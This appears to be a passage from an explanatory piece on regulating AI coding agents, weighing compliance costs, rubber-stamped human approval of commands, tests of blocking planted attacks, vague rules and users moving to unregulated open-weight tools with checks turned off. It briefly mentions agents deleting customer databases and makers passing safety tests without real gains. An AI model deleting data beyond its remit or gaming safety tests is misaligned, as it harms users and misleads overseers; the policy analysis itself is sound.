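Compliance can cost a small maker far more per customer than a large one. If a conformity assessment, audits and legal advice cost $2 million a year, a maker with a million customers pays $2 for each. A maker with 10,000 customers pays $200, which is more than three times the cost of the invented safeguard. If small makers leave the market as a result, customers have fewer alternatives and the remaining companies have less reason to keep them satisfied. New York avoids much of this problem by exempting companies below its revenue threshold, but a small maker's agent can delete a customer's database just as a large maker's can.

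A law could also keep a poor safeguard in use. If a government had required a person to approve every command at the start of 2026, makers would have had to keep the prompts that Anthropic's testers mostly approved without noticing the danger, and would have had less reason to improve automatic reviewers. A rule that requires a result, such as blocking a given share of planted attacks, leaves makers free to find better methods, but regulators need a good test and must keep it up to date. Otherwise makers will learn to pass the test without making their agents safer in ordinary work.

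A vague rule such as "secure by default" can adapt to new technology, but makers may not know what it requires until standards appear or a regulator imposes a fine. Careful companies may then delay useful features, and less careful ones may interpret the rule in their own favor.

Finally, users can switch to tools that the rules don't cover. The EU's liability rules exclude free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, partly so that volunteers don't face claims they could never pay. A programmer annoyed by a regulated agent could connect such a tool to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and turn off every check. Switching like this would offset some of the safety gained among regulated products. If a rule prevented 100 incidents among users who stayed, but users who left suffered 30 more than before, the net benefit would be 70 fewer incidents.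 Switching doesn't always increase the danger. Zed, for example, is open source and turns its sandbox on by default. Regulators can limit switching by choosing safeguards that users barely notice, such as a delay before a deleted database is permanently erased.
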